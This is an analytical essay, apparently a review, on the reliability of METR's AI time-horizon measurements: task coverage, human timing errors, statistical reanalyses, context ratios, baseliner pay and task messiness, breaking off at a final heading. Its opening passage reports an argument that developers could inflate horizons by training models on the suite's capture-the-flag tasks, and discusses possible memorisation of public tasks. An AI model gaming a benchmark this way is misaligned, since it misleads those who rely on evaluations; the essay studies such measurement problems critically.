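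The suite has always had few tasks near the horizons of the best agents. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post by the forum user shash42, drew attention to the range from one to four hours, where most of the leading models of 2025 had their horizons but the original suite had only 14 tasks. Six of those tasks were between two and four hours long, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all six.

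Most of those six were capture-the-flag contests, cybersecurity puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string. The post suggests that Anthropic may have been careful about such skills in early 2025 because they could be misused. If so, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon partly reflects a safety decision about cybersecurity. The post also argues that a developer could raise its models' horizons by training them on such contests. With only six tasks, passing one more raises the success rate in that range by 17 percentage points.

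More long tasks make the estimates less uncertain. Under the old suite, the upper limit of Claude Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times its estimated horizon. After the revision added long tasks, the upper limit fell to 2.3 times the estimate.

That gain was soon lost with Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, with an upper limit 5.5 times the estimate. Cotra counted 19 software tasks in the suite that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably, and never solved the other five. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so METR had no data for most of the interval.

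METR also reran its analysis in March 2026 without the 34 publicly available tasks. Most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's dropped by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, the set of eight-hour machine-learning problems. The revised suite has five of these problems. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its runs. On the same four, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%.

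Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained Opus 4.6 on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. METR's explanation is that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at making things run better or faster, which is what RE-Bench problems involve. Its horizon is therefore long partly because many of the longest tasks happen to suit it. In G theory, this is an agent × task interaction, and five tasks are too few to average it out.

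### Measured and estimated human times

Longer tasks need longer human timings, and METR has not been able to collect many. For some tasks, it instead uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked. In the revised suite, 29% of tasks have one of these substitutes instead of a proper timing. The substitutes are much more common among tasks of eight hours or more, where the revision lowered the share with proper timings from 43% to 16%.

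Kinniment and colleagues added still longer tasks in November 2026, and Newsroom America describes the lengths of those tasks as estimates. Timing tasks that long is expensive. About half of the original attempts at the longer tasks failed. At that rate, getting four successful timings of a 40-hour task would take around eight weeks of paid work, if failed attempts last as long as successful ones.

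Estimates of a task's length are less accurate than timings, though perhaps by less than one would expect. By comparing repeated timings of the same task, METR found that 80% of timings fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length. For estimates, the factor is about four. Averaging the timings of four successful attempts should reduce their factor to about 1.7, while the factor for a single estimate remains about four.

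Random errors in human times can also bias the horizon. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose length was overestimated, so an agent that solves them appears to have solved longer tasks than it has. This inflates the 50% horizons of the best agents.

METR tried two corrections. The simpler one treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which reduced recent horizons by 10% to 15%. The other, SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"), adds extra noise to the human times, measures how much the horizon rises, and projects that relationship backward to estimate the horizon without noise. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes.

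The second correction is very uncertain. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contained, the horizon of Opus 4.6 rose by anywhere from 0% to 150%. METR couldn't rule out any correction between zero and 60% for leading models. Noise made little difference to the 50% horizon of models before Opus 4.5.

The doubling time is less sensitive than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. The intervals for horizons became 14% wider, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting failed human attempts as evidence that a task is long raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical spread between people would multiply or divide horizons by 2.3.

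Errors that grow with task length could distort the doubling time more, but mostly over short periods. METR's tasks span a roughly 10,000-fold range of human times, or about 13 doublings. If the error grew steadily until the longest tasks looked twice as long as they should, one of those doublings would be due to the error, and the estimated long-run doubling time would be about 8% too short.

Suppose the estimates are right for tasks of up to a day but twice too long for longer tasks. A year in which horizons seemed to double three times, and passed the one-day mark, would have had only two doublings, so the doubling time would be six months instead of four. METR reported in January that Tom Cunningham, who works there, had raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler identified a related bias that the public data can't rule out. If METR assigned its strongest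 baseliners to the hardest tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and the true doubling time would differ from the estimate.

### Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis

METR's formula treats all tasks of the same human length as equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian instead gave each of the 228 tasks its own difficulty, θ, and each of the 26 AI models an ability, α:

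log-odds of success = α − βθ

θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

Here f is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined segments, which converts human time t into average difficulty. It can be flat or steep but can't go down, and it is the same for every model. The two effects make a whole task family or a single task harder or easier than human time alone would suggest. METR had also tried splines, but its separate splines for each model did not predict better than the original formula.

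To test their approach, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups. They fitted their statistical model to four groups and predicted the results for the fifth, repeating this until they had predicted every group. They scored the predictions in 12 ways. Their model did better on all 12 than a version of METR's formula with the same slope for every agent, and that version did better than METR's usual method on 11. Much of the gain came from six AI models with horizons between two and 15 minutes. All the curves nearly coincide for the strongest AI models, so the reanalysis changes current horizons very little.

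The most visible result is that between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI, so a horizon in that range is a poor guide to ability. Two agents can have horizons of four and 15 minutes but similar success rates on tasks of every length.

The flat range also complicates the conversion from success rates to horizons, which assumes a constant slope. Suppose high-context work lowers an agent's log-odds of success enough to cut its horizon from five hours to half an hour. The horizon is then at the edge of the flat range, and a slightly larger drop in log-odds could cut it to a few minutes. A horizon corrected for context could therefore be far less certain than the experimental result used to correct it.

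It isn't clear whether the flat range reflects software work in general or just the tasks in this suite. METR notes that the results depend heavily on which kinds of task happen to be common at a given length. The same uncertainty applies to lengths that nobody has tested. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising at the same rate beyond 30 hours. In some other kinds of work, the time a task takes humans is a poor predictor of AI success at any length.

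They also found that for 83% of model-task pairs, every run had the same outcome, all passes or all failures. If a model's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes humans, and runs were independent, about 60% would be unanimous. Some of the difference arises because certain tasks are harder or easier for all models than their length suggests. The rest arises because a particular model may lack a skill that one task requires or be unusually good at another.

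Extra runs of the same task therefore add little information. If the correlation between runs were 0.5, for example, eight runs would give about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. A benchmark developer with a fixed budget would learn more about how a horizon generalizes by testing new tasks than by repeating old ones. An agent's record on a task is also a good guide to its next attempt at that task, but a much weaker guide to how it will do on a different task of the same length.

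The third finding is that Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores, α, match METR's horizons almost perfectly on a logarithmic scale after rescaling, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match. The scores make no direct use of the spline's conversion into hours, yet they match METR's horizons more closely than the horizons Nguyen and Fithian calculated with their own spline do.

So METR's plot shows ability on this suite well, even where the conversion into human time is wrong. The order of the models and the relative gaps between them do not depend much on the formula. The match is weaker evidence about hours or doubling times, because Nguyen and Fithian chose the two rescaling constants to fit METR's horizons as closely as possible. One constant sets the level, and the other sets how many doublings correspond to a given gain in ability. Both measures come from the same runs on the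 same tasks, so their agreement provides no evidence about other work.

### Choosing a different success curve

Nguyen and Fithian's changes mattered most for older models, while other choices in the analysis matter most for the newest ones, whose horizons are close to the length of the suite's longest tasks. Until March 2026, METR's fitting program mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Correcting this lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

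Even without the mistake, the formula can give odd results. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail these, and failures with a predicted probability near zero strongly affect the fit. They make the whole curve shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon. METR demonstrated this by changing the results of Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

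METR then tried about ten other ways of fitting the results, some with curves of a different shape and some with no fixed formula. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. The version with a single slope for all agents best predicted results on task families left out of the fit, and it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over eight hours.

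The corrections can also add up. With SIMEX and without the public tasks, four of the methods give Opus 4.6 a horizon between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes. That is less than half of the published 12 hours and at the lower end of its interval. Most of the alternatives also lower the estimate, so 12 hours was probably too high even for tasks like METR's.

### Average tasks, random tasks and the shape of the trend

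A further problem with the 80% horizon is that "80% success" can mean two things. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, also gave each task its own difficulty, and distinguished 80% success on a task of average difficulty for its length from 80% success on a task drawn at random from all tasks of that length.

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty. If half of the tasks are easier than that by 2 in log-odds and half are harder by 2, its chances are 97% and 35%, which average to 66%. Someone who delegates varied work would care about this average success rate on randomly drawn tasks, and the tasks would have to be shorter for it to reach 80%.

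METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Moss estimated 21 minutes on average tasks and 0.8 minutes on random ones. Moss concluded that METR was measuring success on average tasks, and that its 80% horizons were roughly ten times too long.

A METR researcher replied that the original method is closer to the random-task definition. It fits one curve to all runs at each length, hard and easy tasks together, so variation in difficulty already makes the curve shallower. Moss agreed that METR's figures did not describe average tasks, but doubted that they matched the random-task definition either.

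A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. The statistician suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for real differences in difficulty, which would make tasks look more varied than they are. The dispute shows how little the data constrain 80% horizons. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was 110 minutes on average tasks, 42 minutes by METR's method and five minutes on random tasks.

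Moss also examined METR's assumption that the doubling time is constant, which makes the trend a straight line. Moss compared that line with two accelerating curves and one that levels off, and all four fitted the revised suite's data about equally well. The straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1.

The forecasts differ much more than the fits. On average, the straight line reaches a horizon of 125 years in July 2032, and the faster of the two accelerating curves reaches it in December 2029. The curve that levels off almost never reaches it. METR likewise warned that one forecasting model's date for AI that can automate coding ranges from 2028 to 2050, depending on how strongly horizon growth accelerates.

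The METR researcher who replied to Moss expected the straight line or a slightly accelerating curve to fit better on the longer record, which goes back to GPT-2 in 2019. Moss then refitted all four curves to the full record and still found little difference between them. None of them fit the faster growth that began around 2024 well.

Data from 2026 don't show whether growth is steady or mildly accelerating. Horizons have grown roughly eightfold since Claude Opus 4.5, which is close to the sevenfold a year that Moss's straight line implies. That difference is too small to be informative, because the latest horizon is a rough figure from a different task suite and the January revision alone changed GPT-5's horizon by 55%.

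## Whose working time does the horizon count?

METR's baseliners know their field but are new to the project. Their times therefore include learning how the project works, which someone already working on it would not need to do. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the maintainer of a software package may guess the cause of a bug from earlier bugs, find the right file immediately, and know whether the organization would prefer a quick patch or a thorough fix.

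People spend some of their time getting context even on tasks designed to need little of it. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baseline attempts. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, people often spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Baseliners also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up a network connection. The time people spend looking up such facts counts toward the horizon of an agent that has memorized them.

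### METR's experiment on its own pull requests

METR measured the effect of context using work from one of its own code repositories. Developers describe a bug or a wanted change in an issue. Someone then proposes new code in a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before merging. METR took five recent issues that its staff had needed to fix anyway and that models couldn't have seen in training. One contained two unrelated pieces of work, so METR split it, making six tasks in total.

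METR recorded how long the repository's maintainers took on issues and had outside contractors try the same ones. Three agents, based on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, attempted each issue at least five times. Maintainers, rather than automatic tests, graded every solution as they would a colleague's pull request. They gave it 1 if they could merge it as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed small changes first, and 0 if it needed fundamental rework.

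| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time (score) | Context ratio | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min (1.0) | 16 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min (0.25) | 5.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9-1 | 235 min | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9-2 | 5 min | 69 min (1.0) | 14 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 20 min | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min (0.75) | 19 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

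The context ratio is the time a capable outsider needs for a task divided by the time an insider needs. METR summarizes the four ratios as 5 to 18. Outsiders were also worse at judging the work. When METR had several people grade the same solutions, maintainers' scores correlated with one another at about 0.9, while contractors' correlated at 0.5 to 0.6.

Kwa and colleagues concluded that maintainers' times were a poor guide to the agents' results and that contractors' times were a reasonable one. The predictions below show how large the difference is for the four issues that have both a maintainer's and a contractor's time. They use the horizon formula with a slope of 0.86 and the horizons METR had estimated for the three models (9, 29 and 39 minutes).

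| Agent | Success predicted from maintainers' times | Success predicted from contractors' times | Actual average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 13% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 28% | 36% |
| o1 | 80% | 33% | 43% |

The scores include partial credit, so they are only roughly comparable with success rates. Even so, the success rates predicted from the maintainers' times are far too high for every agent, while those predicted from the contractors' times are within about ten percentage points of the scores.

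However, contractors' times don't predict the individual results. All four issues took contractors between 69 and 113 minutes, yet o1 scored above 0.8 on two of them and zero on the other two. Issue 11 only required simple comments in ten files and took a maintainer less than five minutes, but no agent completed it in about 30 runs.

### From outsiders' hours to insiders' hours

If outsiders' time determines how hard a task is for an agent, the context ratio converts one kind of horizon into the other:

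horizon in insiders' time = horizon in outsiders' time ÷ context ratio

An eight-hour horizon becomes 0.4 hours with a ratio of 18 and 1.6 hours with a ratio of 5. The agent should then succeed about half the time at project work that would take an insider roughly 25 to 95 minutes. A 40-hour horizon, about what press coverage reports for GPT-6 Astra, would become 2.2 to 8 hours.

These ranges understate the uncertainty because they come from four small fixes in one repository, with one contractor time for each. The geometric mean of the four ratios is about 12, but the noise METR found in single timings would make anything from about 7 to 21 plausible.

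Other problems with the data bias the ratio in different directions. The contractor's solution to issue 8 wasn't ready to merge, and finishing it would have taken longer and raised the ratio. Some contractors didn't know a data-management tool that the repository uses, or had to look up what bootstrapping is. Outsiders without these gaps in general skill would have been faster, which would have lowered the ratio. The ratio therefore measures the combined advantage that METR's staff have on METR's code, and context is only part of that advantage.

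The biggest assumption is that the ratio is the same for short and long tasks. The three five-minute fixes have ratios of 14 to 19, while the 20-minute fix has a ratio of less than 6. The ratio would fall like this if outsiders took longer mainly because they needed a fixed amount of time to learn the project. Suppose they need 75 minutes and then work as fast as insiders. A five-minute fix would take an outsider 80 minutes, which is 16 times as long. But a task that took an outsider eight hours would take an insider 6 hours 45 minutes, a ratio of only 1.2.

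A second set of timings also suggests that the ratio falls as tasks get longer. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real issues from large open-source projects. Its annotators estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues had contractors without that preparation try six of the tasks:

| Annotators' estimate | Midpoint METR used | Contractors' average time | Ratio |
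|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes (4 tasks) | 3.9 minutes | 32.9 minutes | 8.4 |
| 1 to 4 hours (2 tasks) | 120 minutes | 131.6 minutes | 1.1 |

The annotators' figures are guesses within wide bands. If the shortest fixes take a prepared engineer close to 15 minutes, the ratio for those fixes is only about 2. Still, both sets of timings suggest that the ratio falls as tasks get longer. If it does, horizons measured in insiders' time double faster than METR's.

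In real jobs, the fixed time an outsider needs to learn the context may be much longer than 75 minutes. Kwa and colleagues note that new employees often need weeks before they contribute much, and that becoming fully productive can take from a few weeks to more than a year. They chose one working month as a milestone partly because an agent with that horizon might be able to learn a job as a new employee does. If a project takes a month to learn, an outsider would be at a severe disadvantage even on a task that takes an insider two days. Dividing by 5 to 18 is therefore a reasonable correction for short fixes in an unfamiliar codebase, but there is little evidence for using it on work that takes days.

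### Would context help the agent?

Discussions of time horizons often conflate two ways context can matter. Humans with context finish a task faster, which shortens the time assigned to it but doesn't change the agent's chance of completing it. The agent may also fail because it lacks context, in which case giving it the missing information would raise its success rate.

METR gave the same issues to people with and without knowledge of the project, so its experiment measures how much faster the insiders were. It doesn't measure how much that knowledge would have helped the agents, because all of them worked without it. The agents' failures could equally come from weaknesses that no background information would fix. METR's own impression was that the agents knew the tools and techniques better than the contractors did, but struggled with the wider context of a real codebase.

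Merging the effects can also lead to double counting, because an outsider's time already includes the work of acquiring context. Once the horizon has been divided by the context ratio, a further deduction for missing context is justified only if agents do worse than their horizons and outsiders' times predict. In METR's small experiment, agents did not clearly do worse.

If context helped agents as much as it helped METR's staff, it would multiply their horizons by 5 to 18. With the same slope of 0.86, that would raise an agent's success rate from 35% to between 68% and 87%. Several experiments in 2026 gave agents more information about a project, and the gains were much smaller.

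The simplest way to provide context is a file in the repository that explains to agents how the project is organized and how to test changes. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested such files with four agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories. Files written by the projects' developers raised success by 2.4 percentage points on average, which could be chance (p = 0.21). Near a success rate of 50%, a gain of that size would lengthen a horizon by about 12%. Files written by language models lowered success by 2 points, which could also be chance. Following the files' instructions led the agents to explore and test more, which raised costs by over 20%.

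Smaller studies reached similar results. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no measurable gain in correctness in three Python repositories, although the data could not exclude a gain of up to 10 or 15 points. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026), an agent solved 33 of 58 tasks from the issue alone, 30 with retrieved background material and 29 with a short description of the code. These differences are not significant either. The documentation probably made little difference because the agent could find most of the same information by reading the code.

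A project's history might contain more information than the current code shows. In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an agent work through earlier tasks from a repository in chronological order, let a memory system store what it had done, and then gave it a new task. They blocked access to the published solutions. Without any memory, the agent solved 73% of the 344 tasks under the block, compared with 93% when it had unrestricted web access.

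On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed, its success rate was 35.3% without memory and 42.6% with the best combination of memory system and history. That is equivalent to a horizon about 1.4 times as long. On 50 tasks that it usually solved, its success rate stayed near 94% and tended to fall slightly with longer or less relevant histories. Chen and colleagues traced 115 failures to the agent following something in its memory that didn't suit the new task, often an old solution applied to the wrong part of the code.

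The raw record of earlier work helped in a different way, reducing the agent's steps by about 34%, with the largest saving during the editing stage. Knowing a project also makes human insiders faster, but a time horizon depends only on whether the agent succeeds, so taking fewer steps would barely change it.

Better ways of selecting what the agent sees may improve results. *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (2026) reports that agents did better at fixing issues and adding features when they could search summaries of past pull requests, linked by shared code and references.

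None of these experiments is a good test of high-context work. Most of the tasks come from well-known open-source projects, whose code the models have probably seen in training. Gloaguen and colleagues used obscure projects, but had a language model rewrite each task as a detailed specification because many of the original descriptions were too vague to test. This put much of the missing context into the instructions. The small gains show that agents usually don't need a guide to code they can read. Few experiments have tested whether agents would benefit from what a team knows but hasn't written in the repository, such as its priorities, past arguments and informal standards.

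### How METR recruited, paid and filtered its baseliners

Even as a measure of outsiders' time, METR's figures depend on who the outsiders were and what they were paid for. METR found its baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks. For the HCAST tasks, 140 people made 563 attempts. In *Against the METR graph*, published in January 2026 by the AI news site Transformer, Nathan Witkin calculates that the tasks used for time horizons had about three successful timings each. He considers this sample far too small and too unrepresentative to support claims about how long tasks take "humans".

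METR's stated target was skilled professionals who might do such tasks for a living. It is unclear whether the recorded times are too short or too long. Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the times too short for typical engineers. But METR also acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still.

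Witkin objects to the pay scheme because METR paid people by the hour while measuring how long they took. METR paid $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses. Anyone who succeeded received a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by all baseliners' average time on the task, and the fastest person received a further bonus at the full rate. Witkin argues that because most people would not be the fastest, they could earn more by working slowly.

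Whether that is true depends on what else they could do with the time. Suppose someone earns $80 an hour and the average time for a task is two hours. Finishing in three hours pays $240 plus an $80 bonus, or $107 an hour. Finishing in 90 minutes without being the fastest pays $120 plus $80, or $133 an hour. The slower worker earns more from this task, but the faster one earns more per hour and can start another sooner. Kwa and colleagues describe the incentive to move on. They think the scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and switch to tasks where they expected to earn more.

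Giving up matters because METR calculates human times only from successful attempts. On the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, and slow attempts were the most likely to be left out. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives the example of two tasks, one that takes people one to ten hours and another that takes them one to 100 hours. Both would get about the same recorded time, because METR mostly stopped attempts after eight hours.

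This filter makes long tasks look shorter than they are, so it lowers agents' horizons. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge the bias and think it may also cause them to underestimate the pace of improvement. They dropped the failures partly because many seemed to have causes that don't apply to agents, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of relevant expertise. In Filan's 2026 interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein suggested using survival analysis, a method from medical research, instead. It would treat an attempt abandoned after three hours as evidence that the task takes that person more than three hours. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis showed that taking failures into account would raise horizons considerably.

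The baseliners' failures also complicate comparisons between agents and people. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the baseliners and got a human time horizon of about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid for up to eight hours per task. They consider that figure artificially low because the baseliners had reasons to quit. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that imperfect human success rates are still a better standard than a fixed 50%, because people also become less reliable as tasks get longer. By that standard, it projects that agents will match people on tasks of any length in roughly 2026 or 2027.

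Pay could also distort the estimated times. The HCAST contributor's task never had a successful baseline, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both earned more if the reported time was longer. The contributor trusts the tester's report but not the arrangement, and points out that METR's data list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. In the contributor's own reanalysis, however, removing all the tasks with estimated times barely changed the trend. METR researchers replied that they had already spent more than $150,000 on baselining and would have liked timings for every task.

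METR did not give Transformer a comment on Witkin's essay before publication. In its list of limitations from the same month, METR addresses some of the same choices without mentioning Witkin. It says that different conventions for human times could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25, and that applying one convention consistently mattered most. For example, using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would raise the average human times by about 25%.

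Witkin also cites the pull-request experiment as proof that METR's human times are inflated. They would be inflated if the horizon were meant to describe insiders. But METR designed the suite's tasks to require little prior knowledge, so a ratio measured on issues that did require it can't simply be applied to them.

Consistency doesn't fully answer Witkin, because the errors may vary with task length. For instance, specialists might save much more time on long tasks than on short ones, which would change the doubling time as well as the horizons. In replies to readers on Transformer, Witkin said the graph should change only the views of someone who doubted that AI was improving at software engineering. That goes too far if the errors affect all tasks alike, because such errors change the level of the trend but not its slope. One reader asked Witkin to predict how much faster a differently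 recruited and paid group would be, and Witkin agreed only to consider it. METR or a critic could test the effect of pay directly by timing a second group that is paid a fixed fee for the same tasks.

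## Do messier tasks give shorter horizons?

Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that agents do worse on METR's messier tasks than on tidier ones that take people equally long, so a horizon for messy work should be shorter. They also found that agents were improving about as quickly on the messier tasks as on the others. If both findings extend to real projects, METR's horizons are too long for messy work, but its doubling time could still be right. The evidence that agents do worse on messier tasks is much better than the evidence that they improve equally quickly on them.

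### Sixteen kinds of mess

Kwa and colleagues defined 16 factors that they expected to be common in real work and to affect agents. Two METR contractors and one researcher marked which factors each HCAST and RE-Bench task had. A task's messiness score is the number of factors it has.

The table applies the definitions to the hour-long data-conversion task from METR's suite and to writing a good research paper. Kwa and colleagues give the research-paper task a total of 9 to 15, depending on the details. The individual answers in the table are illustrative.

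| Concerns | Factor | Data conversion | Research paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and feedback | Scoring needs human judgement | No | Yes |
| | Scoring criteria are partly hidden | No | Yes |
| | The result must meet unstated requirements | No | Yes |
| | The task provides no way to check an answer | No | Yes |
| | It is hard to tell what caused a result | No | Yes |
| Cost of mistakes | Success depends on a scarce resource | No | Depends |
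| | It is hard to return to the starting state | No | Yes |
| | Irreversible mistakes are likely | No | Depends |
| Surroundings | The environment changes by itself | No | Depends |
| | Several things need coordinating in real time | No | Depends |
| | An opponent exploits weaknesses | No | Depends |
| Type of problem | It comes from real life, unsimplified | Yes | Yes |
| | The solver must seek out information | Yes | Yes |
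| | An unusual constraint makes it harder | No | Yes |
| The agent itself | It must modify itself or build its own tools | No | Depends |
| | It must improve its general abilities | No | No |
| Total | | 2 | 9 to 15 |

Irreversible mistakes count as likely if a fairly weak professional would have more than a 20% chance of making a mistake in the first half of the work that permanently lowers the achievable score. The example of unstated requirements is a request to train a small, accurate language model. A model that takes a minute to produce each word fragment might meet the stated targets and still be useless. The unstated-requirements factor applies only if someone or something checks whether those requirements are met.

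### How large is the penalty?

The average messiness score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. To separate messiness from length, Kwa and colleagues predicted success on each HCAST task from its length and compared the predictions with agents' actual success rates. Each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8.1 percentage points. Messiness explained 25% of the variation in success that length did not.

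Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of average messiness. One more point of messiness lowers that chance to 41.9%, a drop of 0.33 in log-odds. With a slope of 0.86, the conversion formula multiplies the horizon by exp(−0.38), or 0.68, so a five-hour horizon becomes about 3 hours 25 minutes.

For larger differences, the answer depends on whether each point costs the same number of percentage points or the same amount of log-odds:

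| Messiness score | Horizon divided by (same percentage points) | Horizon divided by (same log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 (one above average) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 (the highest in the suite) | 11 | 6 |
| 9 (the tidiest research paper) | 56 | 9 |
| 15 (the messiest research paper) | success rate below zero | 89 |

For the messiest tasks in the suite, both versions give horizons shorter by a factor of about ten. One point beyond the suite's range, they differ by a factor of six. Kwa and colleagues intended the 8.1-point figure only as a rough linear approximation, and it can't correct for something as messy as a research paper.

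The size of the penalty is somewhat unclear even within the suite. The caption of the messiness plot defines the outcome as actual minus predicted success, which makes the penalty 8.1 percentage points. Another appendix divides that difference by predicted success. If the regression used the divided version, one more point of messiness would shorten the horizon by only 17%, and a messiness score of 8 would shorten it by a factor of 2.5.

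The effect may also be larger than measured. The average includes many cases where an agent almost always succeeds or almost always fails, so messiness can hardly change the result. The drop is probably bigger on tasks near the agent's time horizon. Random errors in the messiness labels would also hide part of the effect. If they made up a third of the variation in messiness scores, the true penalty would be about 12 points.

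However, Kwa and colleagues chose factors that they thought would trouble the models of the time. They warn that this probably exaggerates the link between messiness and failure, and that corrections based on that link will work less well for much older or newer models. It would be a mistake to apply a penalty estimated on models like o1 to GPT-6 Astra.

Making a task messier doesn't always lower an agent's success rate. Kwa and colleagues took a task that involves finding a fact in a collection of documents, then gave the folders random numbers for names, gave the files meaningless names such as "my_file", and stopped telling the solver which report contained the answer. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%.

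The original instructions mentioned the "AR report". o1 often searched for that exact phrase, found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. Without that clue, it searched more widely. Applied to o1's results with a slope of 0.86, the horizon formula gives 11 minutes on the tidy version and 53 minutes on the messy one. This is one task and about a hundred runs, but it is a clear case where a change that made the work harder for people lengthened the horizon.

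### Why the total can hide a factor that matters

The messiness score gives all 16 factors the same weight. Suppose only four of them vary much in the suite, and those four are equally common and unrelated to one another. The regression gives a penalty of 8.1 points if each of the four lowers success by 8.1 points, but also if one lowers it by about 32 points and the other three have no effect. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to give an agent a particular project, because in the second case only one of the four factors affects success.

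Rare factors have even less influence on the result. When factors are unrelated, the regression averages their effects, weighting each by the factor's variance. A factor present in a share p of tasks has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a factor in half the tasks and about 0.02 for one in 2% of them, so the common factor gets about 13 times the weight. A factor that no task has gets no weight, however badly it would affect agents.

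Several of the factors are rare or absent in METR's suite. According to Kwa and colleagues, a program scores every task, and no task involves interacting with another autonomous agent. Few HCAST tasks require the solver to use a limited resource sparingly. Very few penalize a single mistake, partly because METR wanted to keep down the cost of timing humans. The environment usually stays the same unless the solver changes it. These are some of the main ways real work differs from the suite, and the regression has almost no data on them.

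A simple total also can't show whether factors make one another worse. For example, an irreversible mistake is more dangerous when a decision can't be checked first. If such combinations are common in real projects, adding up the separate penalties would understate the difficulty.

### Were agents improving as fast on messy tasks?

Kwa and colleagues then split the tasks into a less messy and a messier group. In both groups, success on tasks shorter than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. They found no sign of a plateau or of much slower improvement on the messier tasks.

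But the messier group wasn't very messy. The overall average was 3.2, so if the groups were the same size, the messier one could have averaged at most 6.4, and only if every task in the other group scored zero. Even the tidiest research paper scores 9. Equal progress on tidy and slightly less tidy tasks is therefore weak evidence about real projects.

There were also few tasks to compare. An even split of the 104 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks would put 52 in each group, and only some of those take less than an hour. Messier tasks tend to be longer, and very few short tasks have high messiness scores.

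Such a small sample could miss a large difference in improvement between the groups. As a rough calculation, suppose each group has 25 tasks shorter than an hour, and the improvement from early to late models varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, which is plausible because agents often pass every run of a task or none. The 95% margin of error for the difference between the groups would then be about 22 points, or more if many of the tasks were related.

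If horizons doubled every seven months on tidy tasks and every ten months on messy ones, they would grow 16-fold on tidy tasks and sevenfold on messy ones over the 28 months of data. At a slope of 0.86, the slower growth would give an agent a 33% success rate on messy tasks where it would otherwise have had 50%. That 17-point difference is within the margin of error. Under these assumptions, the data could not rule out a doubling time of nearly a year for messy tasks.

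Measuring improvement in percentage points is also a problem because equal gains in success rate don't mean equal growth in horizons. A 40-point gain from 30% to 70% on tidy tasks means the horizon grew about sevenfold, while the same gain from 10% to 50% on messy tasks means it grew about 13-fold. So the horizon for the messier tasks could have been growing faster. A better test would estimate a horizon for each group and compare the doubling times, with a margin of error for the difference.

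The equal gains do count against the pessimistic view that agents were improving only on the tidiest benchmark tasks. If agents had made no progress on the messier group, the resulting gap of 40 points would have been hard to miss, even with so few tasks.

### What the agents did wrong

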